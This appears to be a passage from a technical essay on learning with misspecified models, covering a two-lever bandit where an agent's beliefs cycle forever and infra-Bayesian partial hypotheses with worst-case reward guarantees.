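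Behaviour may also fail to settle. Consider two levers that each give a reward with the following probabilities:

| | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Candidate X | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Candidate Y | 0.5 | 0.8 |

An agent that cares only about the next reward pulls the left lever when it thinks X is more likely than Y. The left lever gives a reward less often than X predicts, so each pull lowers the log odds of X by 0.22 on average. Once Y seems more likely, the agent switches to the right lever, which gives a reward less often than Y predicts, so the log odds of X rise again. The agent switches back and forth forever. It always expects the lever it is about to pull to give a reward with probability at least 0.65, but the true probability is 0.5. Yaw Nyarko published an example of such cycles in 1991, in which a monopolist has a wrong model of demand.

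More exploration does not help this agent. If it pulls both levers equally often regardless of its beliefs, X and Y are equally far from the truth, and its beliefs swing between them as they did for the two coins. If it pulls left two thirds of the time, it becomes certain of Y, and if it pulls right two thirds of the time, it becomes certain of X. The schedule therefore determines the answer, whereas in the M-closed case any schedule that tries both levers infinitely often leads to the same one.

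### Learning a partial description

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, weakens the assumption that the true environment belongs to the model class. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of environments, which may specify some features of the world and leave the rest open. The hypothesis is true if the set contains the actual environment, so the agent can have a true hypothesis without a complete model. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this a possible solution to the grain of truth problem.

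The agent judges a policy by its worst expected value over the environments in the set. In matching pennies, suppose the opponent shows heads in every third round and does something too complicated to model in the others. A hypothesis that describes only the regular rounds is true. Player 1 can win all the regular rounds, and half of the others on average by tossing a fair coin, or two thirds of the total. Player 1 needs no prior over the opponent's full policy to do this.

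The agent must still find out which of its partial hypotheses is true. Much like Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, it can act on the hypothesis under which it expects the most reward and drop that hypothesis if the results fall short. Kosoy proved bounds on the reward lost this way for certain bandits in which each arm has a set of possible outcome distributions.

Such a theorem guarantees a level of reward, the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent's predictions converge to the truth. Suppose the agent's only true hypothesis is that the left lever gives a reward of 1 at least half the time, and this hypothesis places no constraint on the right lever. The agent can secure 0.5 per step by pulling left, and this satisfies the guarantee even if the right lever gives a reward of 1 every time. The guarantee is therefore only as strong as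 the most informative true hypothesis on the agent's list. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees only what the agent could get in the worst possible environment, which may be no reward.
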